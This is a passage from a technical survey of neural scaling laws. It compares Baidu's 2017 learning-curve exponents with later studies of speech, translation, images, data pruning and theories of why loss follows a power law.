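In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained 13 transformers to transcribe and translate speech. The models have 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters and learned from up to 360,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages, about 30 times as much audio as Baidu had. The team used the same training settings for every model, whereas Baidu had searched for the best network at each training-set size.

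On a test in 102 languages, a power law in model size predicted each language's error rate well, with an R² (the share of variation the fit accounts for) of about 0.95. The amount of training audio in a language predicted its error rate only loosely, with an R² of about 0.5.

The second figure is weaker evidence against Baidu's learning curve than it seems, because it comes from a graph that plots all the languages together, whereas a learning curve compares different amounts of audio in the same language. Languages spelled much as they sound, such as Spanish and Italian, often had lower error rates than English or French despite having less training audio.

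The OWLS team also made that comparison, training a model with 1 billion parameters on random samples of 11,250 to 180,000 hours, then doubling the total with recordings from another collection, YODAS. Results improved in most languages as the samples grew, but got worse in a few. Cantonese was one of these, probably because of interference from Mandarin. Korean, Polish and Dutch improved little between 22,500 and 180,000 hours, then improved a lot when the team added YODAS. The model's size stayed the same, so limited capacity can't explain that plateau. More likely, the extra hours from the first collection added little variety in those languages. This result supports what Baidu's speech team suspected in 2015, that variety matters as much as the number of hours.

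New recordings did much less for the largest model. The table shows word or character error rates on four standard tests.

| Parameters | Hours of audio | Mandarin | English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 180,000 | 6.2% | 2.3% | 7.8% | 17.5% |
| 9 billion | 180,000 | 4.8% | 1.9% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| 18 billion | 180,000 | 4.8% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| 18 billion | 360,000 | 4.8% | 2.0% | 7.2% | 15.0% |

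With Baidu's exponent of 0.3, doubling the data should cut the error rate by 19 percent. Here the largest cut is 4 percent, and two of the four error rates don't change. The comparison is rough, because the total hours doubled but the hours in each language may not have. English, with an error rate of 2 percent, has little room to improve, but Korean, at 15 percent, almost certainly has more.

The curve for model size also bends. Averaged over six English tests, the word error rate fell from 12.1 percent with 0.25 billion parameters to about 7.1 percent with 2 billion and 6.3 percent with 9 billion. On a log-log plot, the slope is 0.26 over the first step and 0.08 over the second, so a single power law would underestimate the next model's error rate.

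An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests why an error rate can bend in this way. Japanese and Chinese have several ways of writing the same sounds. Larger models did much better than small ones in these languages, but barely better when the researchers converted everything to one script before counting mistakes. The small models already recognized the sounds correctly, and the extra parameters mainly helped with choosing the right characters. An error rate combines several kinds of mistake, and each kind can change differently as models grow.

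### Speech recognition built on a language model

Many newer speech recognisers attach a speech encoder, which turns sound into lists of numbers, to an existing language model, which writes the transcript. A small connecting layer converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (Mu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the Chinese company Tencent from OpenAI's Whisper encoder and a Qwen language model with 7 billion parameters. The team trained it on 2,000 to 10,000 hours of Mandarin and compared several training methods. The slopes below are calculated from the paper's average character error rates.

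| Parts trained on the new recordings | Error, 2,000 hours | Error, 10,000 hours | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting layer | 20.86% | 17.80% | 0.10 |
| Connecting layer and language model | 13.85% | 11.31% | 0.13 |
| Connecting layer, language model and encoder | 15.78% | 10.43% | 0.26 |
| Connecting layer and language model, with an encoder already trained on all 10,000 hours | 9.32% | 8.23% | 0.08 |

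The slope is steepest, at 0.26, when every part of the system is trained on the new recordings. This is close to Baidu's 0.30, which is also for character errors. But a Chinese character carries far more information than an English letter, and both the encoder and the language model had already been trained on other data, so I would not conclude much from the similarity.

At least up to 10,000 hours, training the encoder first gives the lowest error and the shallowest slope, because the encoder has already been trained on all the recordings. This method's curve therefore shows only how much the connecting layer and the language model gain from more data.

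Mu and colleagues summarise their best method with a power law of compute:

character error rate = 28.24 × C^(−0.18)

where C is measured in units of 10^15 operations. The exponent is more than twice the slope for data, even though the size of the model never changes. The reason is that C includes the one-off cost of training the encoder, which makes up about three quarters of the compute in the smallest run and 38 percent in the largest. A fivefold increase in data therefore only doubles the compute, and the same improvement looks steeper. In much longer runs the encoder's cost would hardly matter. At 100,000 hours the formula predicts an error rate of 5.9 percent, while continuing the slope for data gives 6.9 percent. As with OpenAI's rule for model size, part of the exponent comes from how the researchers counted compute.

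### Translation: steeper than language modelling

Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained transformers to translate three languages into English. The models had 0.4 to 56 million parameters outside the embeddings, and the training sets ranged from 40,000 to 50 million sentence pairs. Jared Kaplan had led OpenAI's 2020 study, and the team fitted that study's joint formula for data and model size, which has no floor on the loss. The third column of the table assumes a model so large that only the data limits its performance.

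| Task | Data exponent | Loss left after ten times the data | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian to English | 0.38 | 42% | 0.11 |
| German to English | 0.35 | 45% | 0.13 |
| Chinese to English | 0.43 | 37% | 0.12 |
| OpenAI's language models | 0.103 | 79% | 0.076 |

Baidu had also found a larger exponent for translation than for language modelling, but it had measured the two differently. Here both use the same formula and the same measure, cross-entropy, and the gap is wider. A likely reason is that the source sentence determines most of the translation's content. This lowers the loss floor, and a line fitted without a floor term is steeper when the floor is low.

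These results neither confirm nor refute Baidu's exponent of 0.128, because they measure cross-entropy and Baidu's exponent describes the share of wrong tokens. The exponent of 0.35 for German resembles the 0.30 and 0.36 that Baidu got from networks of fixed size, but those exponents also describe the share of wrong tokens, and they come from fits that included a constant for the networks' limited capacity. Bansal and colleagues also measured cross-entropy, and their shared exponent of 0.285 came from much larger training sets.

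Small runs predicted the exponents well. When Gordon and colleagues refitted the formula using only 3 to 6 percent of the data, no exponent changed by more than 0.026. Over a 32-fold increase in data, an error of 0.026 in an exponent would by itself shift the predicted loss by about 9 percent, while the loss should fall by around 70 percent.

Forecasts from very small datasets failed at first. Below about 40,000 sentence pairs, the loss stayed at around 7.8, slightly worse than predicting tokens only from their overall frequency. The vocabulary had 30,000 tokens, and about half of them never appeared in such a small sample. With a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, the loss followed the power law again. The amount of data a model needs to do much better than guessing therefore depends partly on how the developer splits text into tokens. This matters most for languages with few translated sentences,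 where a forecast would be most useful.

The team also linked the loss to BLEU, the standard score for translation quality. For a given language pair and vocabulary, BLEU rose exponentially as the loss fell, although the relation was noisy for scores below 15. The team used this relation to estimate that, for Tagalog and Swahili, paying translators about $60,000 would roughly double the available data and raise BLEU by 10 to 15 points.

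### Lower loss, worse translations

That estimate depends on a lower loss leading to better translations. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) found that a lower loss sometimes doesn't improve translations. They trained transformers at Google to translate between English and German on 2.2 billion sentence pairs, enough that data never limited the models. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters.

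Adding layers to the encoder, which reads the source sentence, had a different effect from adding them to the decoder, which writes the translation, so the total number of parameters could not predict the loss. Instead the team fitted

loss = floor + a × (encoder size)^(−p) × (decoder size)^(−q)

If the encoder and decoder both grow tenfold, the loss above the floor shrinks by a factor of 10^(p + q), so p + q acts as a single exponent for the whole model. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) uses this to study models that translate into several languages. For a fixed total number of parameters, the best share for the encoder is p/(p + q). The decoder's exponent was larger on every test set, so the decoder should get more than half of the parameters. An ordinary model with equal numbers of encoder and decoder layers gives the decoder about 55 percent, which was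 close to ideal.

The team also tested the formula by fitting it to models in which only the encoder or only the decoder had grown, then predicting the loss of models in which both had. The predictions accounted for 99.8 percent of the variation, even for models larger than any in the fit. These exponents are for model size, though, so they can't be compared directly with Baidu's learning curve for translation, which plots error against the amount of training data.

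The exponents changed greatly with the origin of the test sentences. In some test sets, professional translators started from sentences written in the source language. In others, they started from sentences written in the target language and translated them into the source language. Bringing the loss to within 0.05 of the floor took a model 2.5 times the size of the baseline on the first kind and 11 times on the second. On the first kind, the model predicts human translations, which tend to be simpler and less varied than original writing and so require less capacity. OpenAI's language models, by contrast, had nearly the same slope on web pages, books and Wikipedia.

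BLEU rose steadily as the loss fell when the target sentence was the original. When the source sentence was the original, the largest models had the lowest loss but a lower BLEU score than medium-sized ones. BLEURT, a score from a neural network trained to judge translations, showed the same pattern. Both scores compare the output with one human translation, so they may undervalue a good translation that is worded differently. The result is still a concern, because people who use a translation service mostly submit text originally written in the source language.

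Enlarging the decoder reduced the loss more effectively than enlarging the encoder, but among models with the same loss, those with larger encoders translated better.

The scaling curve also failed to hold for models trained on back-translated text. Ghorbani and colleagues had a model with 380 million parameters translate German web text into English, then trained new models on the resulting pairs. Beyond about 400 million parameters, larger models did better on the training data but worse on every test set. The team suspected that a model stops benefiting from added size once it is larger than the model that made its data, but did not test this.

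### Images: a curve that flattens at both ends

In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Google researchers trained transformers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images labeled by a partly automatic process. They then adapted each network to ImageNet and measured its error. In one test they trained only the final layer, using ten photos per category, and in another they trained the whole network on all of ImageNet.

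For more than two orders of magnitude of compute, the error of the best networks followed a power law. At both ends it flattened, so the researchers added two constants:

error = a × (C + d)^(−b) + c

Here C is compute, c is the error floor, and d keeps the error from growing without limit as compute shrinks, since even a network that has learned nothing is sometimes right by chance. Baidu's 2017 sketch of a learning curve and the 2019 formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues also level off at both ends.

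The largest network reached an ImageNet error of 9.55 percent, a record at the time. Baidu's line gives an error of 1.8 percent for 3 billion images. As with the Instagram networks, noisy training labels may account for part of the gap, but mistakes in ImageNet's own labels don't explain it, because the error was still 9.2 percent on a version of the test with corrected labels.

Part of the floor belongs to the test, as a comparison with an earlier network of 928 million parameters shows.

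| Test | Error, earlier network | Error, largest vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with corrected labels | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| ObjectNet, a harder set of photos | 41.3% | 29.5% |

The new network made more than a quarter fewer mistakes on the second test, although judging by the first test alone, image recognition would seem to have almost stopped improving.

More images helped only when the network was large enough. The smallest transformers had the same error at every dataset size, while the largest still improved when the dataset grew from 1 billion to 3 billion images. A network with 303 million parameters stalled at 27 percent error with 30 million training images and reached 19 percent with the larger datasets.

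These results support the shape of Baidu's curve, but they can't confirm its exponent of 0.309. Baidu trained and tested on ImageNet and varied the number of images. Google's main curve shows how well a network transfers from one image collection to another as compute increases.

### Choosing which examples to keep

Baidu's curves describe training on random samples of data. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, and they suspected that improving on the power law would require changing the dataset itself, for example by filtering it. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out when this should succeed.

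The machine that learns to sort fish into "short" and "long" is an example. Most randomly caught fish are far from the cutoff and add no information, so the error shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of fish. If the machine instead trains only on the fish closest to the middle of the range where the cutoff could still lie, each fish halves that range, and ten narrow it about a thousandfold. But finding a fish inside such a narrow range takes a catch of a thousand or more. The error falls exponentially with the number of fish the machine trains on, but somebody still has to catch as many as before.

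Sorscher and colleagues derived a similar result for a simple classifier with many inputs. To keep the exponential gain, a developer has to discard a larger share of the data as the collection grows. With a fixed share, the curve returns to the same power law that random sampling produces. It is better to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful, but the easy ones when it is scarce.

The method also needs an accurate ranking of the examples. In the theory, a roughly trained model ranks them by their distance from its decision boundary. If that boundary is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24 percent of a very large collection brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46 percent.

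In experiments with ResNets on two small image collections and on ImageNet, the error did fall faster than a power law. The practical gain on ImageNet was modest, because even the best rankings let researchers discard only about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy. Networks pretrained on other images needed much less data. One performed as well when trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, as when trained on all of it.

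*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) is more pessimistic. It argues that methods which score examples one by one generally fail when a developer keeps 30 percent of the data or less, the range where the exponential gain should be largest. Baidu's exponent depends on taking examples at random as well as on the task, but none of these studies made selection work well enough to replace the power law at scale.

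### Extrapolating a curve that bends

Fitting a floor accurately is hard even when the data looks clean. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a vision transformer on Google's collection of 300 million images and plotted its ImageNet error against the number of examples it had seen. The points formed a straight line on logarithmic axes, but power laws with a floor fitted them almost equally well with any exponent from 0.24 to 0.40. An exponent of 0.24 best fitted the first 500 million examples, while 0.40 best predicted the error at 1 to 2 billion.

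The curve with the larger exponent predicts less improvement from further scaling, because a steeper curve needs a higher floor to pass through the same points and so levels off sooner.

Part of the problem is that small training sets fall outside the power-law region and distort the fit. The team's solution was

(error − floor) / (guessing error − error)^α = β × m^(−b)

where m is the amount of data. If α is 0, this is the ordinary power law with a floor. If α is larger, the curve stays near the guessing error at first and joins the power law later. The team tried it on artificial data in which a fifth of the labels were wrong, so that the true floor was exactly 20 percent. The ordinary formula worked only after they had removed all the points from before the power-law region. The new one worked with those points included.

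Across 90 tasks in image recognition, translation and language, the new formula gave the best forecast more often than its rivals. But the team fitted each curve to the first half of its range and predicted the second half, so they never extrapolated by more than a factor of two, while Baidu's 2019 forecasts reached 33 to 971 times beyond its data.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) models more complicated curves by smoothly joining several power laws, with a "break" wherever the slope changes. With enough breaks, such a formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for it. The paper reports that a few breaks are usually enough and that the formula extrapolates accurately. But no formula can locate a break well beyond the last measurement, because the data contain no sign of it.

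*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) sensibly concludes that a forecast should come with a range, and its method predicts a range of possible curves instead of a single one. The width of that range may be more useful than the best guess to a developer about to pay for a large run.

### The 2017 exponents beside the later ones

| Field | Baidu, 2017 | Later exponent for data | Comparable? |
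|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.30, character errors | 0.26, character errors in Mandarin (Mu and colleagues) | Roughly |
| Translation | 0.128, wrong tokens | 0.35 to 0.43, cross-entropy (Gordon and colleagues) | No |
| Translation | 0.128, wrong tokens | 0.285, cross-entropy (Bansal and colleagues) | No |
| Images | 0.309, top-1 error | 0.24 to 0.40, error after transfer, against examples seen (Alabdulmohsin and colleagues) | No |

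The speech figures are the closest to a fair comparison, and they agree fairly well, but the later one rests on a fivefold range of data. The OWLS results are a reason not to extrapolate beyond that range, since performance on some languages stopped improving long before all the data had been used. For images, 0.309 lies inside the later range, but so would almost any plausible value. The later network was also trained on up to 2 billion examples from a collection of 300 million images, so the count includes repeats, which Baidu's did not.

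Baidu's 2019 forecast that about 390,000 hours of audio would cut character errors to 4 percent has still not been properly tested. OWLS used nearly that much audio, but it covered 150 languages and the tests were different. A proper test would require that much audio in one language, a search for the best model at every training-set size, and Baidu's measure of error.

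## 2020 to 2026: predicting the exponent for a new kind of data

Hestness and colleagues measured exponents in four fields but had no theory to explain them. A developer deciding whether to collect a new kind of data would like to know the exponent in advance, because ten times as many recordings of factory machines, for example, might halve a model's error or lower it by a tenth.

Researchers have proposed several formulas for the exponent since 2020. The formulas work well on artificial data. On real data, the most successful one predicts the exponents for two collections of text, but it needs measurements from a trained model.

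### One architecture for images, video and math

Baidu had used a different network in each field, which made its exponents hard to compare. Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI trained the same kind of transformer on web photos, video, images paired with captions, and computer-generated math problems. They converted all the data into sequences of tokens and trained the networks to predict the next token. An 8-by-8-pixel photo, for example, becomes 192 tokens, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. For larger photos and video, a second network first compressed each picture into a few hundred codes.

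| Data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for compute | Loss floor per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (from GPT-3) | 0.070 | 0.048 | not fitted |
| Photos, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | 3.12 |
| Photos, 16×16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 2.64 |
| Photos, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| Photos, 64×64 pixels as 256 codes | 0.13 | 0.11 | 3.99 |
| Video, 256 codes per frame | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1.01 |
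| Math problems | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The exponent for language looks far lower than the rest, but it is the only one in the table from a fit that doesn't include a floor on the loss. Even GPT-3's losses were too far from leveling off to give a meaningful estimate of that floor. The exponents in the table can't confirm Baidu's, because Baidu varied the amount of data.

The first three photo rows show the same pictures at different resolutions, and raising the resolution from 8×8 to 32×32 pixels was enough to nearly halve the exponent. Halving the reducible loss takes about 18 times the parameters at 8×8 and about 200 times at 32×32. A developer who used the 8×8 exponent to plan a model for 32×32 pictures would predict that making the model 100 times larger leaves 33 percent of the reducible loss, when 55 percent would remain.

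The math figures show how uncertain such fits can be. Loss should fall more slowly with compute than with model size, because extra compute has to be split between a larger model and more training, but the math exponents show the reverse. The two fits also give different floors for the loss, 0.28 when model size varies and 0.14 when compute does. The team suspected that weight decay, a form of regularization, had distorted the compute fit.

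Models trained on images and captions together had a different exponent for each. Loss fell with model size at an exponent of about 0.16 on image tokens and 0.037 on captions. With ten times the parameters, about 69 percent of the reducible loss on images would remain, compared with 92 percent of the total loss on captions. Some of this gap again arises because the caption fit included no irreducible loss. Putting the image before the caption, so that the model could use it to predict the caption, raised the caption exponent only to 0.039.

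The order of prediction may matter too. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict a tiny version of a picture first, then larger and larger ones. The loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.20, compared with 0.13 for the 256-code photos in the table, although the pictures and codes also differed.

In the same experiment, the share of wrong tokens fell with an exponent of only 0.010. From the smallest model (18 million parameters) to the largest (2 billion), the loss fell by about 61 percent and the share of wrong tokens by about 5 percent. Tian and colleagues describe their loss as the part above a floor but mention no floor for the error rate, and this mismatch could account for much of the difference. Many tokens may also fit a given spot in a picture equally well, so a model can assign better probabilities without its first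 guess being right more often.

### An allocation rule that looked universal

The relationship between compute and the best model size did seem to carry over from field to field. For every kind of data, the best size grew as compute raised to a power between 0.64 and 0.75, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had found for language. Henighan and colleagues called these exponents nearly universal and recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models.

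For language, later teams corrected that exponent to about 0.5. The 2020 study used much the same method in every field, so the agreement between fields could come partly from the method. The correction might be smaller for pixels than for text. Much of the error for text came from leaving out the parts of the network that handle a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, whereas a pixel model chooses among only 256 color values.

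### Counting the dimensions of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, tried to derive the exponent from geometry. If a model approximates a smooth curve with N straight segments, each segment has length 1/N, and its error is proportional to the square of that length, or 1/N². If the loss is the square of that error, it falls as 1/N⁴, so the exponent is 4.

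On a surface, the same model has to cover two dimensions with N flat patches. Each patch is then 1/√N wide, and the loss falls as 1/N². In d dimensions, the width is N^(−1/d), and

exponent = 4/d

Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and cross-entropy behaves like squared error when the predictions are nearly right. The formula therefore applies to ordinary training if N is the number of parameters.

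The d in the formula is much smaller than the number of pixels or words in an example. Each photo of a chair on a turntable contains thousands of pixel values, but one number, the chair's angle, determines all of them, so d is 1. Researchers call the set of realistic examples the data manifold, and they call d its intrinsic dimension.

To estimate d, Sharma and Kaplan recorded the numbers in a trained network's last hidden layer for thousands of examples. For each example, they compared the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. The second neighbor is typically about 41 percent farther away than the first in two dimensions, but only about 1 percent farther in 50 dimensions. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and tends to underestimate d beyond that.

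They tested the formula on artificial data by training "student" networks of different sizes to imitate a "teacher", a random network with between 2 and 19 inputs. The exponents agreed closely with 4/d. When they changed the loss from squared error to other powers of the error, the exponent changed as the theory predicts. When a teacher added up the outputs of two smaller teachers, one with three inputs and one with six, the exponent depended only on the harder, six-input part, so the students had evidently learned the two parts separately.

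The formula also matched small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, but it did not predict the exponent for language. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which would mean about 53 dimensions, but the last layer of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters had more than 90. This is consistent with the theory, in which 4/d is a minimum because data with a simple structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. However, a minimum of 0.044 can't determine whether the exponent is 0.05 or 0.10.

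The estimated dimension also depended on which layer and which tokens the researchers used. Activations from the first attention layer had 50 to 80 dimensions, which would fit the measured exponent well, but Sharma and Kaplan saw no good reason to prefer that layer. Tokens from a single passage had only about 7 dimensions, which would mean an exponent of 0.57.

Even where the formula works, it needs a trained network. It can still save compute, because d changed by only about 10 percent between the smallest and largest student networks, so one small model could replace a whole series of training runs.

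### When the exponent should be 1

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the theory from model size to data and explained why some exponents should not depend on the data. If a model of fixed size trains on far more examples than it has parameters, it falls short of its best possible performance only because of sampling noise. The variance of that noise shrinks as 1/D, where D is the number of examples, so the exponent is 1. A similar argument gives an exponent of 1 for the width of a very wide network with a fixed training set. They call these cases variance-limited.

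In the opposite case, the model is large enough to fit every training example, and its error depends on how far a new example is from the nearest training example. That distance shrinks as D^(−1/d), which again gives an exponent of about 4/d. The team calls this case resolution-limited.

This distinction explains much of the gap between the theory of the 1990s and Baidu's measurements. Amari's exponent of 1 applies to the first case, whereas Baidu enlarged its networks along with the data and so always measured the second. Even its fixed-size translation networks, with exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, were trained on at most about eight tokens per parameter. Bahri and colleagues observed an exponent of 1 by training networks with only about a thousand parameters on far more examples than that.

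*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues that the two cases always occur together, at least in linear models. The exponent for whichever is the bottleneck, data or model size, depends on the data, and the exponent for the other is 1. A developer who adds more of whichever is scarce therefore gets the slower rate.

The evidence for an exponent of 1 is strong, since it appeared with several datasets, architectures and measures of loss. The evidence for 4/d is weaker. It held in teacher-student experiments, but the researchers describe the relationship on standard image datasets as "less clear".

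Their experiments with image classifiers suggest a more practical rule. When they merged the 100 categories of an image collection into fewer, broader ones, the exponent for data stayed the same. When they added random noise to the images, the exponent changed a great deal. If this holds more widely, a developer could reuse an exponent for a new labeling task on familiar images but would have to measure it again for images from a new source. So far the evidence comes from two small collections and one type of network.

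The same paper gives a formula for predicting the exponent without training a network. It applies when the importance of the i-th most important pattern in a dataset falls as i^(−(1+α)). If a model trained on D examples learns roughly the first D patterns, the total importance of the patterns it has missed is about D^(−α), so α is the exponent for the loss. The prediction worked for networks that combine fixed, random features of the input, but the networks developers use learn their own features and improved noticeably faster.

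Some researchers now use the theory in reverse. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.54 for data on molecules and infers from it that the data has at least 7.4 dimensions. This inference could help researchers understand molecules, but it can't test the formula unless someone measures the dimension separately.

### Exponents from the statistics of text

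*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three explanations for the exponents that depend on data. One alternative to the geometric explanation starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common and most are rare. Dębowski reviews this approach and proves a general version of it in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025).

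The simplest example is an artificial text in which every sentence states one yes-or-no fact. Some facts come up often and others almost never. A model can predict the answer only if it has seen the fact before. If the number of different facts grows as t^0.8, where t is the number of sentences, the chance that the next sentence contains a new one shrinks as t^(−0.2). The reducible loss is proportional to that chance, so the exponent for data is 0.2. If the model can store only a limited number of facts and keeps the most common ones, similar reasoning gives an exponent of 0.25 for model size.

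The 0.8 is an estimate made by running a compression program on real text. These predictions therefore don't require training a neural network, but they are not very accurate.

| Source | Exponent for data | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from word statistics | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI, no floor | 0.095 | 0.076 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.285 | 0.339 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.366 | 0.348 |

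Dębowski compares the predictions with OpenAI's exponents, which are much lower than predicted. Chinchilla's exponents are higher than OpenAI's and are a fairer comparison, because both they and the theory describe the loss above a floor. The theory also implies that the exponent for model size is larger than the one for data, which is true of Chinchilla's original fit but not of the refit. Measured exponents vary so much between studies that Dębowski doubts any derivation of this kind could account for all of them.

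Cagnetta and colleagues came closer for both children's stories and Wikipedia articles with the formula γ/(2β), where β is how quickly the link between two tokens weakens with distance and γ is how much a longer context helps.

Counting pairs of tokens is enough to find β, but estimating γ takes a trained language model. The researchers found nearly the same γ with different kinds of transformer and with Mamba, a newer network that processes text step by step. Each collection of text should therefore need only one training run instead of a series, as with the dimension of the data, but that run has to be large enough for the estimate of γ to settle.

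It is also uncertain whether the predictions hold for larger datasets. Even with the largest training sets in the study, the models could use only a few tens of preceding tokens. For Wikipedia, using ten times as many would take about 76 times as much text. The links between tokens in Wikipedia also weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the researchers used only the rate at shorter distances. If the longer-distance rate takes over in larger datasets, the exponent will change at the dataset sizes developers want to predict.

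### Or is the exponent always one third?

*Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper by Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT, argues the opposite, that the exponents for large language models hardly depend on the text. It attributes them to three features these models share.

The first is softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Moving a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 takes a further increase in the scores, but the error signal that drives the increase fades as the prediction improves. According to the paper, this makes the loss fall as training time to the power −1/3, where time is the number of training steps weighted by the learning rate. When a model sees each piece of text only once, more steps mean more data, so data has the same exponent.

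The other two features concern the network's size. A network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with each other, and the resulting loss is proportional to 1/width. Its layers also make similar small corrections whose errors average out, which leaves a loss proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters grows as width² × depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, it grows as the cube of the width, and the exponent for model size is also one third. When compute is split optimally between data and model size, the exponent for compute is one sixth.

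These numbers are close to Chinchilla's, but the fits supporting them are weaker evidence than they look. In most of them, Liu and Gore set the exponents to the theoretical values and fitted only the coefficients and the floor. When they also fitted the exponent for training time, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models, which is better evidence. The Pythia fit for width and depth uses only six models to determine three constants, and they call this part less conclusive.

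The two theories give different forecasts for a thousandfold increase in data. The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts that 28 percent of the reducible loss would remain for the children's stories and 38 percent for Wikipedia, while a fixed exponent of one third predicts 10 percent for both.

Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many tokens, and the text determines the exponent. Later, its predictions become more confident, and the effect of softmax determines the exponent instead. The loss floor could also explain some of the disagreement, because Cagnetta's team estimated γ without subtracting a floor. A curve with an exponent of one third has an apparent slope of 0.141, the figure predicted for Wikipedia, when 42 percent of the loss is above the floor.

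Longer learning curves for the same two collections would test this. If the exponent is fixed, the values fitted to both curves should approach one third once the fit allows for a floor. If the text determines the exponent, the two values should remain different.

A second test would vary the amount of distinct text and the number of training steps separately. Most large training runs increase both together, so they can't show which one lowers the loss. According to Liu and Gore, the number of steps limits training once the text is varied enough, so eight times as many steps should halve that part of the loss even if the model rereads the same text. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, rereading can't reveal links between words that are too weak to distinguish from noise in that text, so the loss should stop falling at a level set by the number of distinct tokens. Running this experiment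 on both collections would show whether the exponent depends on the text or on the training process.

### Learning language from sound

Speech is a demanding test of any rule derived from text because it carries the same language in a different form. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained over 50 transformers to predict the next token in recordings, without transcripts. A separate network had converted the sound into 25 tokens per second, from a vocabulary of 500. The models had 20 million to 823 million parameters, and the recordings totaled about 160,000 hours.

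The losses followed the same formula as Chinchilla's. As with text, model size and data should grow at about the same rate when compute increases. The exponents were lower, at 0.25 for model size and 0.24 for data, compared with 0.35 for both in an earlier study of text.

This is a problem for the idea of a universal exponent, unless that idea applies only to text. Liu and Gore limit their argument to data in which the next token is fairly predictable, and speech tokens may not be predictable enough. The theory from Cagnetta's team doesn't easily explain the result either. Speech needs many more tokens than text for the same words, but stretching every distance between tokens by the same factor would change only the coefficient, not the exponent.

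Grouping the speech tokens into longer units lowered the exponents further, to about 0.15. The fitted floors cast doubt on this drop, even though it resembles the effect of image resolution. Grouping doesn't change how unpredictable a whole recording is, so each longer token should have a higher floor. If the original floor of 1.73 is right, the new one should be about 3.0, but the fit gave 1.42. If both losses are averages per token, at least one floor is wrong, and the exponents fitted with it are unreliable too.

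Cuervo and Marxer also tested how well the models had learned English, and compared them with Pythia models trained on text. In each test, a model had to give a higher probability to the better of two options, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence.

| Test | Exponent, text | Exponent, speech | Compute that speech needs to match a tenfold increase for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | about 1,400 times |
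| Staying on topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | about 36 times |
| Sensible story endings | 0.046 | 0.017 | about 510 times |

The paper summarizes this as skill growing "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly" with speech. The disadvantage grows with scale. Matching the gain from a tenfold increase in compute for text takes 1,400 times the compute for speech, and matching the gain from a hundredfold increase would take about 1.9 million times. The best speech model scored 61.3 percent on grammar, and a large text model scored 80.0. At an exponent of 0.021, closing that gap would take about 320,000 times as much compute.

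These exponents probably exaggerate the difference, because guessing alone earns 50 percent and only the points above that reflect knowledge of grammar. For a speech model that scores 61.3, those 11.3 points grow with an exponent of about 0.11, while for a text model that scores 70, the 20 points grow with an exponent of about 0.23. A tenfold increase in compute for text then corresponds to roughly a hundredfold increase for speech. This disadvantage is still larger than the loss suggests, since the fitted formulas imply compute exponents of 0.175 for text and 0.12 for speech. Someone who had correctly predicted the loss curve for speech would therefore have been too optimistic about how soon the models would learn grammar.

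The researchers also used a speech synthesizer to make 72,000 hours of recordings of simple children's stories. At every size, models trained on these stories did better on the topic and story tests than models trained on the same number of tokens from audiobooks. A model can take in only about a dozen spoken sentences at once, enough for a whole short story but not for the plot of a novel.

Mixing speech with text had a similar effect. Cuervo and Marxer's comparison includes two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. One learned from speech alone, while the other started as a text model and then learned from both speech and text.

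| Test | Speech only | Speech and text |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Staying on topic | 72.9% | 82.9% |
| Sensible story endings | 54.8% | 61.0% |

Text helped with meaning but hardly at all with grammar. A comparison at one model size can't show whether mixed training makes the scaling curve steeper or only shifts it. For a developer planning a much larger model, that difference would matter most.

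### Borrowing an exponent from other datasets

Without a reliable theory, a developer could use the exponent from similar datasets. Ding tested this with the 18 data tables from the 2026 student study. For each method, Ding fitted one exponent to all the tables but allowed each table its own coefficient and floor.

| Method | Shared exponent | Data needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
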